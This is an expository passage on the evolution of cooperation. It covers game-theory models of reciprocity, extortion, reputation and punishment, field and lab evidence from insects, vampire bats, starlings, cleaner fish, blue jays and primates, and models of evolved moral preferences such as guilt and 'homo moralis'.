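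Mistakes can also make a strategy more stable. They create situations that would otherwise never arise, so selection can act on how the strategy responds to them. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that if there is always some chance of error, a strategy can be an ESS provided it is the best response to itself after every possible course of play. Both a modified tit for tat and "always defect" meet this condition. Errors therefore remove the obstacle to stability that Boyd and Lorberbaum found, but they do not favour cooperation.

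### Extortion and generosity

William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describes how a player can use reciprocity to exploit a partner. The player's strategy forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. For example, an extortioner can ensure that it always gains twice as much as its partner.

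The donation game gives a simple case. Suppose Alice never cooperates after Bob defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after Bob cooperates. In a long game, Alice then cooperates 5/7 as often as Bob. If Bob cooperates in a fraction z of the rounds, the average payoffs per round are

Alice: 3z − (5/7)z = (16/7)z

Bob: 3 × (5/7)z − z = (8/7)z

Alice gets exactly twice what Bob gets. Bob's payoff is highest when z is 1, so trying to improve it leads Bob to cooperate more. At best Bob earns 1.14 a round and Alice 2.29, while a fair partnership would give them 2 each. Press and Dyson conclude that a player who only adapts to raise its own score will give in to extortion. A player who understands what Alice is doing can refuse to cooperate until Alice offers better terms.

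Extortion does worse in an evolving population because extortioners eventually meet each other. Two players who each cooperate only 5/7 as often as the other eventually stop cooperating altogether. A population of extortioners therefore earns nothing, and cooperators can invade it. Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) that selection instead favours generous strategies, whose players bear the larger share of the loss when cooperation fails. If Alice always returns cooperation and forgives half of Bob's defections, each defection by Bob eventually lowers Alice's total payoff by 2.5 and his own by 0.5. Bob still does best by cooperating, and two players who both use Alice's strategy each earn the full 2 per round.

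Hilbe and colleagues call strategies like this "partners" because their players aim for mutual cooperation and retaliate when exploited. Players using "rival" strategies try never to earn less than their opponent. Large populations, long relationships and rare errors favour partners, while small populations favour rivals. With only a few competitors, a player can get ahead by lowering the others' payoffs, even if its own payoff also falls.

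Experiments with people partly support this. In two experiments described by Hilbe and colleagues, participants played against a computer program without knowing it was one. The extortionate program outscored each of its human opponents, but the generous program earned more on average, because people gave up some of their own payoff to avoid being treated unfairly. When participants were told they were playing a program, they cooperated equally with all versions. People may therefore resist extortion less when they know the extortioner is a machine.

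### Reputation

Tit for tat works only between players who meet repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity extends the idea to strangers: people help those who have helped others. Suppose each pair meets only once, and a "discriminator" helps everyone except those it knows to be defectors. Let q be the chance of knowing a partner's record. Discriminators earn b − c from each other, while a defector among them gets b only when its partner doesn't know its record, for an average of b(1 − q). Discriminators resist defectors if

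q > c/b

Nowak lists indirect reciprocity among the five rules for the evolution of cooperation. In the example, players must know their partner's record more than a third of the time. The mathematics is the same as for tit for tat, except that q, the probability of knowing a partner's record, replaces w, and payoffs are counted per meeting. When q is 0.9, discriminators again need to make up 1/18 of the population to spread.

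The derivation assumes that the records are accurate and that refusing to help a defector doesn't harm one's own record. The second assumption fails under the simplest rule, image scoring, because helping raises a person's score and refusing lowers it, whatever the reason. If Bob, a discriminator, refuses to help a known cheat, Carol may then refuse to help Bob.

The "good standing" rule avoids this by excusing people who refuse to help someone in bad standing. "Stern judging" also condemns those who help someone bad. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) reviews work that found eight such rules able to maintain cooperation. All eight count helping a good person as good and refusing a good person as bad, but they differ in how they judge behaviour towards bad people. To judge Bob under any of them, an observer must know both what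 he did and what reputation his partner had at the time, which depended on how still earlier partners had behaved. Observers who start with different information can therefore judge the same act in opposite ways.

Righi and Takács tested this in simulations of 240 players on random networks, where players saw only local interactions. Stern judging always died out because its players never recovered from misjudgments that began with random early moves. Among the strategies based on reputation, the one that used information from a mutual contact usually did best. Tit for tat beat them all as long as players remembered perfectly how each partner had behaved. Reputation thus matters most where direct experience is missing or unreliable, but it works only with a dependable source of information.

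### Punishment

Reciprocity is hard to target at individuals in large groups. If ten people maintain a well together and one shirks, the others can stop contributing, but that also hurts those who did their part. They can instead punish only the shirker, with a fine, a beating or exclusion.

People usually have to give something up to punish others, while everyone in the group benefits, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, call this the second-order free-rider problem and describe two ways around it. A group can pay specialists such as police to punish, or people may punish because it improves their reputation, which brings them help later. They also set out to test a related theory, in which people enforce the norm by exploiting those who break it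 rather than by making a sacrifice to punish them. If it is acceptable to steal from people with selfish reputations, those who enforce the norm profit and need no further incentive.

In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed "moralistic" strategies, in which people cooperate, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish. Suppose each of ten people loses 1 point by doing a required job, and each gives up 0.2 points to fine a shirker 0.5. A shirker saves 1 point but loses 4.5 in fines from the other nine. Once nearly everyone complies, punishers give up little because there is hardly anyone to punish. If each person slips up in one round out of a hundred, each spends about 0.018 points per round on fining others. Someone who does the job but never fines anyone saves only this amount, and a small risk of being fined for leniency is enough to cancel it.

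This calculation does not include the benefit of the job, so the result would be the same if the job were useless or harmful, such as binding a daughter's feet or informing on the neighbours. Boyd and Richerson themselves concluded that moralistic punishment can stabilise any costly behaviour, whether or not the group gains from it. Punishment can therefore keep a cooperative norm in place, but something else has to explain why the group has that norm rather than a worse one.

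Redhead and colleagues studied how 496 people in four rural Colombian communities use reputation and punishment. Each participant saw photographs of the community's adults and decided, for real money, whom to give coins to, whom to take coins from, and whom to punish by paying 1,000 pesos to remove 4,000 from that person. Participants gave to people they considered generous, and took from and punished people they considered selfish. People known throughout the community as generous also received more, and those known as selfish were punished more.

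The researchers kept decisions secret, so participants could not improve their reputations through the games. They may have been following habits formed in daily life, where others are watching. Participants took money from 41 to 59 percent of possible targets, depending on the community, but punished only 1 to 3 percent. Norms may need little punishment when most people comply, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. But the widespread taking suggests that many people, at least in these games, preferred to enrich themselves when they could do so secretly.

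### Many possible equilibria

Repetition permits cooperation but does not guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, if w is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what mutual defection would give.

Many of these equilibria favour one player over the other. Suppose Bob always cooperates while Alice cooperates only every other round, and both switch to permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. In the long run, Alice averages 2.5 per round and Bob 0.5. With w = 0.9, neither gains by deviating, because both would earn nothing afterwards. Unequal power can push people towards such arrangements. In an experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe, one randomly chosen player could replace a partner every ten rounds, and the replaced partner earned nothing while sitting out. Players with this power cooperated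 much less than their partners, yet kept their partners cooperating.

Which equilibrium a population reaches depends partly on its starting mix of strategies, as with the 1/18 threshold for tit for tat. It also depends on how often players make mistakes, how many competitors there are and what new strategies appear. Hilbe and colleagues report that people in laboratory games cooperate more when they expect more rounds, when the benefit is large relative to the cost, and when errors are rare. None of these conditions guarantees cooperation. "Always defect" remains an equilibrium at every value of w, even when the players will almost certainly meet again.

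## What animal societies show about cooperation

Models show the conditions under which cooperation could last, but not which animals meet them. Biologists have looked for relatedness, repeated exchange, choice of partner and punishment in insects, birds, fish and mammals. Kinship is the best-supported explanation. Reciprocity is much harder to prove, and some of the most cooperative animals cooperate largely because others force them to.

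### Insect colonies

Most female ants, honeybees and social wasps are workers, which raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. Hamilton's rule explains this most easily if the queen mated with only one male. Males of these insects hatch from unfertilised eggs and have a single set of genes, so a father passes the same genes to all his daughters. A worker's relatedness is therefore 3/4 to her full sisters and 1/4 to her brothers. The average is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring, so selection favours helping if working in an established nest gives even a small advantage. If the queen mated with ten males, relatedness among her daughters falls to 0.3. A worker then has to raise about 1.8 extra siblings for each offspring she gives up.

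In some living social insects, colony members are not closely related, which led the biologist E. O. Wilson to propose that close relatedness was a result of colony life rather than a cause. Biologists tested the idea by collecting data on the mating habits of 267 species and using the insects' family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. The data covered eight separate origins of colonies with workers, and in all eight the ancestral queens most probably mated with a single male. Queens with more than two effective mates occur only in lineages whose workers can no longer mate and found their own colonies, so relatedness fell that far only after workers had lost the option of leaving.

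The comparison cannot show whether monogamy came before colony life or arose along with it. Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports Wilson's objection that the data leave out many lineages that never evolved such colonies. If females in those lineages also tend to mate only once, monogamy does not distinguish the lineages that evolved colonies from those that didn't. Monogamy could still have been necessary for colonies to evolve, since Hamilton's rule depends on costs and benefits as well as relatedness.

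Workers in many species can still lay unfertilised eggs, which would become their sons, yet few do. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) asked whether relatedness or coercion explains this restraint in nine species of wasp and the honeybee. In these species the queen, the workers or both kill eggs that workers have laid, which biologists call policing. A policing score of 98 percent means that a worker's egg has only 2 percent of the survival chance of a queen's egg. Five of the ten species show the pattern:

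| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |

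Fewer workers had active ovaries in species where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94 across the ten species. In colonies with a queen, workers refrained from laying eggs least where they were most closely related, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they refrained voluntarily for the sake of their relatives. Only in colonies without a queen, where policing stops, did fewer workers lay eggs when relatedness was higher.

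Low relatedness also gives workers a reason to police each other's reproduction. A worker's relatedness to her sister's son is half her relatedness to the sister. In a honeybee colony that is 0.15, less than her relatedness of 0.25 to a son of the queen, so she gains by destroying her sister's egg. If the queen had mated with only one male, the worker's relatedness to her sister's son would be 0.375, and she would do better to leave the egg alone. Human punishment has a second-order free-rider problem, since people can benefit from punishment while leaving others to carry it out. The problem is mild in honeybees because workers gain from their own policing and killing an egg takes little effort.

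Ten species are a small sample, and colonies that have lost their queen differ in other ways too. For example, the colony may be dying, so a worker has less to lose by laying eggs. But in honeybees, fewer than one worker in a thousand has active ovaries while the queen is present, and more than one in three does when she is gone, which is hard to explain without enforcement. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think that high relatedness was probably needed for workers to evolve at all, but that sanctions are now the main reason they don't lay. The fact that honeybee workers almost never lay is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave if their eggs weren't destroyed.

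### Food sharing among vampire bats

A common vampire bat usually returns from a night's feeding with either a large meal of blood or none. Females that have fed regurgitate some blood for hungry roost-mates, who need it more than a full donor does. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson concluded that sharing among wild bats depended equally on how closely the bats were related and on how much opportunity they had to reciprocate.

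In *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) reviewed the field data from Costa Rica. Of 110 blood donations, 70 percent were from mothers to their own pups. Among 21 others in which the researchers knew how the bats were related, 16 were between close relatives and only one was between unrelated bats. The original test of reciprocity used nine captive bats, with only one related pair among them. On six occasions a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat that it had fed earlier, and on four of them it did. That is more than chance would predict, but the sample is very small for a textbook example of reciprocity.

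*Food sharing in vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) describes a larger experiment that gave reciprocity better support. Carter and Wilkinson withheld food from one captive bat at a time and recorded 204 donations over two years. How much food a bat received from a partner predicted how much it gave that partner, and adding relatedness did not improve the prediction. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 percent were unrelated, close to the 67 percent expected if bats ignored kinship. However, these bats had lived in one cage for years, and unrelated bats in the wild may have fewer chances to form such ties.

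The amount of blood a vampire bat gave correlated only weakly (0.28) with what the recipient had given it at the last opportunity, so the bats were not playing tit for tat. Hungry bats received blood from about four partners each time, and the exchanges evened out over months.

Feeding unrelated bats may work as insurance for a vampire bat, because one that feeds only its mother and sisters gets nothing on a night when they are hungry too. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* describes an experiment in which researchers fasted 14 females and then temporarily removed or fasted the bats that had fed them before, including ten close relatives. Females that had fed more non-relatives received more blood from outside the family when they needed it, according to the news report *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will* (2015).

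In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) caught female bats at two distant sites in Panama, put strangers together and followed them for 15 months. Grooming developed in about half of the possible new pairs, and food sharing in only 11 percent. In pairs that came to share food, grooming usually came first. The more one bat groomed another, the more likely the other was to feed it later, and the grooming rate rose until the first food donation and then levelled off. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, whereas random giving would have produced four or five such pairs.

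The researchers call this "raising the stakes". A bat risks a little grooming on a stranger and gives blood only if the relationship develops. Small first steps make it much easier for reciprocity to start. In the repeated donation game with a continuation probability of 0.9, tit for tat had to exceed 1/18 of the population before it could spread among defectors. If the first round has a tenth of the usual stakes, the threshold falls to 1/180, because a reciprocator then loses only 0.1 to each defector it meets.

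Bats were also slower to share food with strangers when familiar partners were available. In the pairs and small groups where strangers came to share food, the first donation took 18 days on average, compared with 232 days in the large group that mixed strangers with familiar bats.

The bats' exchanges look like reciprocity, but nobody has shown that a cheat would lose its donors. The decisive test, which Carter and colleagues say still needs to be done, is to stop a bat from returning favours and see whether its partner then gives less.

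### Helpers at the nest

Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60 birds in which several pairs breed and others help feed and guard the chicks. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 years of observations, covering 40 breeding seasons, 410 nests and 563 helpers.

Helping rates rose with kinship and were 76 percent higher when relatedness between helper and breeder was 0.19 rather than zero. But more than half of the help from birds born in the group went to non-relatives. Even on days when a helper could choose between a relative's nest and a non-relative's, it helped at the non-relative's nest about 40 percent of the time.

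Starlings often switch between breeding and helping others breed. In most birds that breed cooperatively, an individual helps while young and breeds later, so the breeders it helped seldom get the chance to help it. Of the starlings whose whole lives were recorded, 73 percent switched roles more than once. Earl and colleagues found 528 pairs in which they could have observed reciprocal help, and observed it in 142. Pairs that reciprocated helped each other at 2.7 times the rate of other pairs, after accounting for relatedness. On average, 272 days passed between giving help and receiving it.

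The preference for relatives was detectable after three breeding seasons of data, but reciprocity only after 27. Older studies that found a preference for relatives but no reciprocity may have been too short to find it.

The starling result is still a correlation. Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if help went both ways at any time, so two birds that nested close together and got on well would count even if neither tracked favours. They controlled for several such possibilities, including distance and the total help a bird received from its group. The pattern also came mainly from immigrants. Females born in the group often helped non-relatives too, even though they never bred there and so could not receive the same help in return.

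The evidence from reindeer is more mixed. Mothers sometimes nurse one another's calves, although milk takes more energy to make than anything else a mammal mother produces. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (Engelhardt, Weladji and colleagues, 2023) followed 25 mothers with calves in 2012, and in 2013 two groups of eight, one of close relatives and one of distant relatives. In 2012, mothers more often nursed the calves of mothers who had more often nursed theirs. The 2013 groups did not show this pattern. Relatedness had no detectable effect on how often one mother helped another, and mothers who received more help overall also gave more overall.

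The last finding fits "generalised reciprocity", the rule of helping anyone after receiving help from someone. This rule takes less memory than tit for tat, because an animal doesn't have to recognise who helped it. But calves also steal milk, often by joining a mother while her own calf is suckling. If several calves crowd together, their mothers will all seem to give and receive a lot of help, even if none of them follows a rule about favours.

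### Doubts about animal reciprocity

Similar objections apply to most of the other evidence. Carter (2014) notes that other researchers have disputed every claim of reciprocity in animals, including the experimental ones, and that most reviews conclude it is very rare or absent outside humans. *Game theory in biology* is less negative, describing the question as unsettled, with a growing tendency to look for other explanations.

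Cooperation that looks like reciprocity may instead be help between relatives whose kinship observers have missed. It may also be mutualism, in which both animals gain at once and neither would do better by cheating. Mutualism may explain why small birds mob a hawk, even though each seems to take a risk for its neighbours and expect them to do the same later. A parent with a nest nearby has its own reason to start, and birds that join a large mob run less risk and are more likely to drive the hawk off, so they may need no repayment.

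A third possibility is pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal helps because the recipient's ordinary, selfish behaviour will then benefit the helper. Starlings in larger groups survive better and raise more young, so a starling that feeds a stranger's chicks may gain because the chicks survive and stay in the group. The chicks have no reason to cheat, since they benefit the group just by living in it.

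Earl and colleagues reply that these explanations are compatible. A bird may help partly because a larger group is safer and still gradually come to favour partners who help more. That preference would be enough to put cheats at a disadvantage, though it is very unlike tit for tat. This seems the fairest reading of the starlings and the bats. Many searches for animals that keep a strict tally of favours have failed, so such animals are rare at best. Animals that gradually favour good partners are probably more common than the sceptical reviews suggest, but the evidence for this comes from long observation, with few experiments.

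### Cleaner fish and their clients

Partners of different species cannot be relatives, so something other than kinship must sustain cooperation between them. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish of Indo-Pacific reefs, eats parasites off larger "client" fish. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects the client's skin, but doing so harms the client and amounts to cheating.

Cleaner fish and their clients meet often enough for retaliation to matter. *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish* reports that one cleaner makes an average of 2,297 inspections a day and that some clients visit up to 144 times a day. According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, clients that are bitten usually swim off if they can reach several cleaners, but usually chase the cleaner if it is the only one in their territory.

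The client acts on its own behalf whether it swims off or chases the cleaner. Swimming off is partner choice. The cleaner gets one mouthful of mucus but loses the rest of the meal, and the client needs to remember only the last few seconds. Chasing is punishment, which makes sense for a client that has to come back to the same cleaner.

Cleaners also punish each other. A male and a female often clean the same client together, and if the female takes a bite of mucus, the client leaves and the male loses his meal too. He may then chase her, to protect his own food supply rather than the client. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* tested established pairs using plastic plates in place of clients, and found that females cooperated more when paired with a male they did not know.

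*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* found that well-fed cleaners cheated less than hungry ones, both in the field and in three experiments with live clients. This is surprising because a hungry cleaner depends more on its clients and might be expected to treat them better. When plastic plates were used instead of live clients, the effect disappeared if the temptation was high, and even full cleaners took the food they preferred. The clients' responses reduce cheating but do not eliminate it.

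### Patience, counting and memory

Reciprocity is worthwhile only to an animal that gives enough weight to later rewards. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with eight pairs of blue jays. In each pair, one bird chose freely between two perches, "cooperate" and "defect", while the experimenters controlled the other bird's moves. The first bird got four food pellets if both cooperated, six if it alone defected, two if both defected and none if it alone cooperated.

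These payoffs are a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, plus two pellets per round whatever happens. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is therefore worthwhile only if the next round counts for more than half (c/b) as much as the present one. A jay may value the next round less than that, even if the round is certain to happen. Stephens and colleagues cite experiments in which the first second of delay cut the value of food to animals by as much as half.

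The researchers had the stooge either always defect or play tit for tat. Separately, they either delivered food after every round or let it pile up in a transparent box that opened after every fourth. Impatience matters less with the box, because the bird gets its food at the same moment whether it cooperates or defects. Over four rounds against tit for tat, constant cooperation puts 16 pellets in the box and constant defection puts in 12.

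Each jay first learned to cooperate under payoffs that rewarded it, then made 1,000 choices under prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Against a partner that always defected, cooperation fell towards zero with or without the box that delayed the food. Against tit for tat, cooperation stayed high with the box, but when the food was immediate, five of the eight birds gradually came to defect and three kept cooperating. For most of the jays, cooperation therefore depended on both a partner that reciprocated and a reason to consider more than the immediate reward. Stevens and Stephens (2004) report that in an earlier experiment jays cooperated readily when there was no temptation to cheat.

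The stooge received two pellets in every round, whatever the free bird did, so a free bird that "cooperated" did not get its partner any more food. The experiment shows when jays can learn to pass up a quick gain for a larger one, but it does not test whether they care for their partner.

Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argue that limits of this kind explain why reciprocity is so rare in animals. They describe the value of a delayed reward as

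V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay and k the rate of discounting. They give estimates of k of 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for people. Suppose an animal pays 1 now for a certain return of 3 later. The favour is worth doing as long as 3/(1 + kD) is greater than 1, which means that the delay must be less than 2/k:

| | k | Longest delay at which the favour is worthwhile |
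|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.67 per second | 3 seconds |
| Rat | 0.17 per second | 12 seconds |
| Human | 0.014 per month | about 12 years |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in patience between animals and people, since the animals were waiting for food and the people for money. But the measured difference would have to be off by a factor of millions for pigeons to be as patient as people.

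In Stevens and Hauser's account, an animal that trades favours needs more than patience. It has to judge whether it got back as much as it gave, and many animals count exactly only up to about four. It must also remember who owes what, which gets harder with every additional partner. Even people change strategy when their memory is strained. Volunteers who had to play a memory game between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma switched from strategies like win-stay, lose-shift to a generous tit for tat.

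The starlings seem to be a counterexample, as they returned help after nine months on average. Earl and colleagues reply that the cognitive argument applies only to calculated reciprocity. An animal that comes to like partners who treat it well, and to avoid those who don't, does not need to predict future returns or keep count of past favours. Similarly, blue jays store acorns every autumn instead of eating them, even though they are impatient in the laboratory. They do not have to work out what an acorn will be worth in January, because natural selection has favoured jays that store.

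Long-term cooperation can therefore come from an evolved habit or attachment, or from an ability to weigh distant rewards. The second route suggests that calculation can support cooperation as well as undermine it. A pigeon that could weigh rewards a month away would have far more opportunities for beneficial exchange, and Stevens and Hauser cite evidence that people who discount future rewards less cooperate more. But foresight supports cooperation only when the partner can respond. Reducing the jays' impatience did not increase their cooperation with a stooge that always defected, and a patient agent has no more reason than an impatient one to help somebody who can never return the help.

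### Unprompted helping in primates

To test whether an animal wants to help, experimenters need a situation in which helping brings it no benefit. In 2005, the anthropologist Joan Silk and colleagues let captive chimpanzees choose between an option that gave food only to the chooser and one that gave the chooser the same food and also fed a familiar companion in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the second option no more often when a companion was there than when the next enclosure was empty.

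In other experiments, chimpanzees have helped people by handing them out-of-reach objects without any reward. They may treat food differently because they compete over it, or they may respond when they see someone struggling but miss a need that nobody signals. The 2005 result suggests only that chimpanzees do not look for chances to feed one another.

In 2014 the anthropologist Judith Burkart and colleagues published results from the same test in 24 groups of 15 primate species, including humans. An individual could move food within reach of others in its group while getting none itself. The best predictor of how often a species gave food was how much infant care came from individuals other than the mother. Marmosets and tamarins, whose fathers and older siblings carry and feed the young, gave readily, and so did human children. Chimpanzee mothers, by contrast, raise their infants largely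 alone.

This is the main evidence for the cooperative-breeding hypothesis. Where infants survive only if several adults look after them, selection favours adults who notice a need and respond before anyone begs. That motive can then extend to other members of the group. If the hypothesis is right, humans owe their helpfulness partly to ancestors who shared the care of children, and not only to the intelligence they share with other apes.

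The comparison covers only fifteen species, some of them closely related, and shared care goes along with other traits such as tolerance around food, so it cannot establish whether shared care causes prosocial behaviour. It does count against the idea that prosocial motives grow with intelligence. Marmosets have small brains and do worse than chimpanzees on many reasoning tests, yet they were more generous. Sociability alone is not enough to produce prosocial behaviour either. *Dynamic Duos?* reports that Jamaican fruit bats showed none in a test in which one bat could release another.

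### Outsiders and other species

Animals that help one another seldom help everyone. In the vampire bat experiments, when one bat shared a small cage with three companions from another site, familiar bats shared food in 6 of 11 possible cases and strangers in only 2 of 20. This preference for familiar bats persisted after bats from both sites had lived together in the large group.

Indifference to other groups can turn into violence, and cooperation makes the violence more effective. Male chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory together. John Mitani and colleagues reported in 2010 that the chimpanzees of Ngogo in Uganda had killed neighbours over ten years and then enlarged their territory by about a fifth. A lone male would have had little chance of doing either. Kindness to the losing group is not favoured in models of competition between groups.

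Some animal groups accept newcomers and can benefit from them. Starling groups raise too few young to replace the birds that die, so they would disappear without immigrants. Immigrants also have the clearest reciprocal ties. Vampire bats accept strangers after months of grooming.

Lasting cooperation between species usually takes the form of an exchange, as with cleaner fish, whose clients can leave or retaliate. Without an exchange, most animals eat other species, compete with them or ignore them. Even animals that help their own kind feed on other species to do it. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, but that blood often comes from sleeping cows, and wasps that spend their lives feeding their sisters give them chewed-up caterpillars.

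## Why selection can favour caring over calculating

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, yet people feel sympathy, guilt and loyalty, which sometimes lead them to give up things that would have helped them reproduce. Part of the explanation is that someone who is fond of a good partner can do them a favour without having to forecast what it will bring. But this doesn't settle whether an agent that could make the forecast would be better off without feelings for others.

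Even if payoffs decide who reproduces, selection can favour an agent that aims at something other than its own payoff. Others respond to what an agent wants as well as to what it does, so aiming directly at its own payoff can leave an agent with less. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of models in which individuals inherit motives instead of fixed strategies. Their motives determine how they play, and their payoffs determine which motives spread. Alger credits the economist Robert Frank, and Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, with starting this work.

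### Guilt as a commitment

Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions commit people to behaviour that will later be against their interest. A trust game shows how such a commitment can benefit the person who makes it. Alice can give up 1 point so that Bob receives 3. If she does, Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice receives 3.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives nothing | 0 | 0 |
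| Alice gives and Bob returns the favour | 2 | 2 |
| Alice gives and Bob returns nothing | −1 | 3 |

A selfish Bob returns nothing, since that leaves him with 3 instead of 2. Alice foresees this and gives nothing, so Bob ends up with 0. Now suppose Bob would feel guilty about betraying Alice, and the guilt would bother him more than losing a point. He will return the favour. If Alice knows this about him, she gives, and each of them earns 2. Bob is better off because he has a motive that rules out his most profitable move. He doesn't suffer from the guilt, because he never betrays her. A promise would not have the same effect, because a selfish Bob would make one and then break it.

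All of this depends on what Alice knows. Suppose she can't tell guilt-prone people from selfish ones and knows only that a share x of the population is guilt-prone. Giving then earns her 2x − (1 − x), or 3x − 1, on average, so she gives to everyone as long as x is above one third. Selfish people earn 3 from her and guilt-prone people earn 2, so guilt declines until only a third of the population has it, and Alice stops giving. Alger reports more generally that when people meet at random and cannot observe each other's motives, a population of people who each maximise their own payoff resists any motive that would lead to different behaviour.

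Alice's judgement does not have to be perfect, however. Suppose she recognises Bob's type with probability q and otherwise learns nothing about him. While guilt-prone people are rare, she gives only to those she recognises. They earn 2q and selfish people earn nothing, so guilt can start to spread even if q is very small. Once more than a third of people are guilt-prone, she also gives to people she can't read. Guilt-prone people then earn 2 and selfish people 3(1 − q), so guilt keeps spreading only if q is above one third. In general the condition is

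q > c/b

which is also the condition for cooperation through reputation, except that q is now the chance of knowing what Bob wants instead of what he has done. If q is lower than this, the population settles at about one third guilt-prone people and two thirds cheats.

Fakery harms guilt-prone people more than gaps in Alice's knowledge do. Suppose guilt-prone people show some outward sign, such as blushing, selfish people can imitate it with a success rate of p, and Alice gives to everyone who shows it. Guilt-prone people earn 2 and selfish people earn 3p on average, so selfish people do better if they succeed more than two-thirds of the time. They then multiply until the sign is so unreliable that Alice ignores it, at which point guilt-prone people earn nothing either.

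Readable motives do not always favour kindness, either. Alger gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort reduces the other's catch. Two self-interested people earn 16 each. Suppose one of them is paired instead with a spiteful person, who subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own when deciding what to do. The spiteful person will fish hard whatever happens, so the self-interested one cuts back and earns 14.98, while the spiteful one earns 16.02. This is only slightly more than the 16 that self-interested pairs earn, but it is enough for spite to spread when it is rare.

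The result is reversed in joint work where each person's effort makes the other's more productive, because an altruist's partner responds by working harder. If the two efforts reinforce each other as strongly as they interfere in the lake, the stable motive gives the partner's payoff a third as much weight as one's own, compared with minus one fifth in the lake. When people can read each other's motives, selection therefore favours whichever motive, caring or hostile, draws the most useful response from others.

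### "What if everyone did this?"

Cooperative motives can also survive when nobody can read them, provided that people who share a motive meet more often than chance would have it. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which motive is stable in that case. They considered every continuous way of ranking outcomes, and the mathematics led them to a type they called *homo moralis*. Write E(x,y) for the payoff from playing strategy x against strategy y. *Homo moralis* chooses x to maximise

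(1 − κ)E(x,y) + κE(x,x)

The first term is ordinary self-interest, given what the partner is doing. The second is the payoff the person would get if the partner did the same thing. Alger compares this second term to Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the "degree of morality".

In the donation game, cooperating lowers the first term by (1 − κ)c and raises the second by κ(b − c), a total change of κb − c. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates if κb exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule with κ in place of relatedness.

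The stable value of κ is exactly r, the degree of assortment. Consider a rare mutant that plays z while everyone else plays x. A fraction r of its meetings are with mutants like itself, so its average payoff is

(1 − r)E(z,x) + rE(z,z)

This is what *homo moralis* maximises when κ equals r. Such people have already chosen the strategy that would make a mutant most successful, so no mutant that behaves differently can do better. With any other value of κ, a mutant can sometimes do better. Among full siblings, cooperators can invade a selfish population when b = 3 and c = 1, by Hamilton's rule. Among cousins, where r is 1/8, residents with a κ of 1/2 cooperate and earn 2, but a rare defector averages 2.6.

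In the donation game, *Homo moralis* makes the same choices as an altruist who gives weight r to the partner's payoff. The two differ in the stag hunt, where a hunter can always catch a hare worth 1, but two hunters who both go for the stag get 3 each. Suppose the weight is 1/2 for both types and the partner is going for a hare. An altruist also goes for a hare, because chasing the stag alone would help nobody. *Homo moralis* goes for the stag, which it values at 1.5: half of the 0 it would get alone plus half of the 3 it would get if the partner did the same. Alger shows that in this game *Homo moralis* is stable, while altruism of the same strength may not be.

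*Homo moralis* ignores how well the partner is doing, so this kind of morality is not a prosocial motive. It also does not protect strangers, because when people meet at random, r is zero and *homo moralis* is purely selfish.

### Cooperating without looking

People tend to trust a colleague who immediately agrees to read a paper more than one who first asks how long it is. In his 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism, Trivers warned against people who make amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may later lead them to cheat. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) modelled this idea as a game in *Cooperate without looking*.

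In each round, Alice receives an envelope containing the amount she would gain by betraying Bob. She can open it or leave it shut, and then she cooperates or defects. Bob sees both choices and decides whether to stay. If he stays, there is another round with probability w. Suppose cooperation earns each of them 1 per round and w is 0.9, so a lasting relationship is worth 10 to each. Betrayal earns Alice 2 in 90% of rounds and 20 in the other 10%, and Bob always loses 20 when she betrays him.

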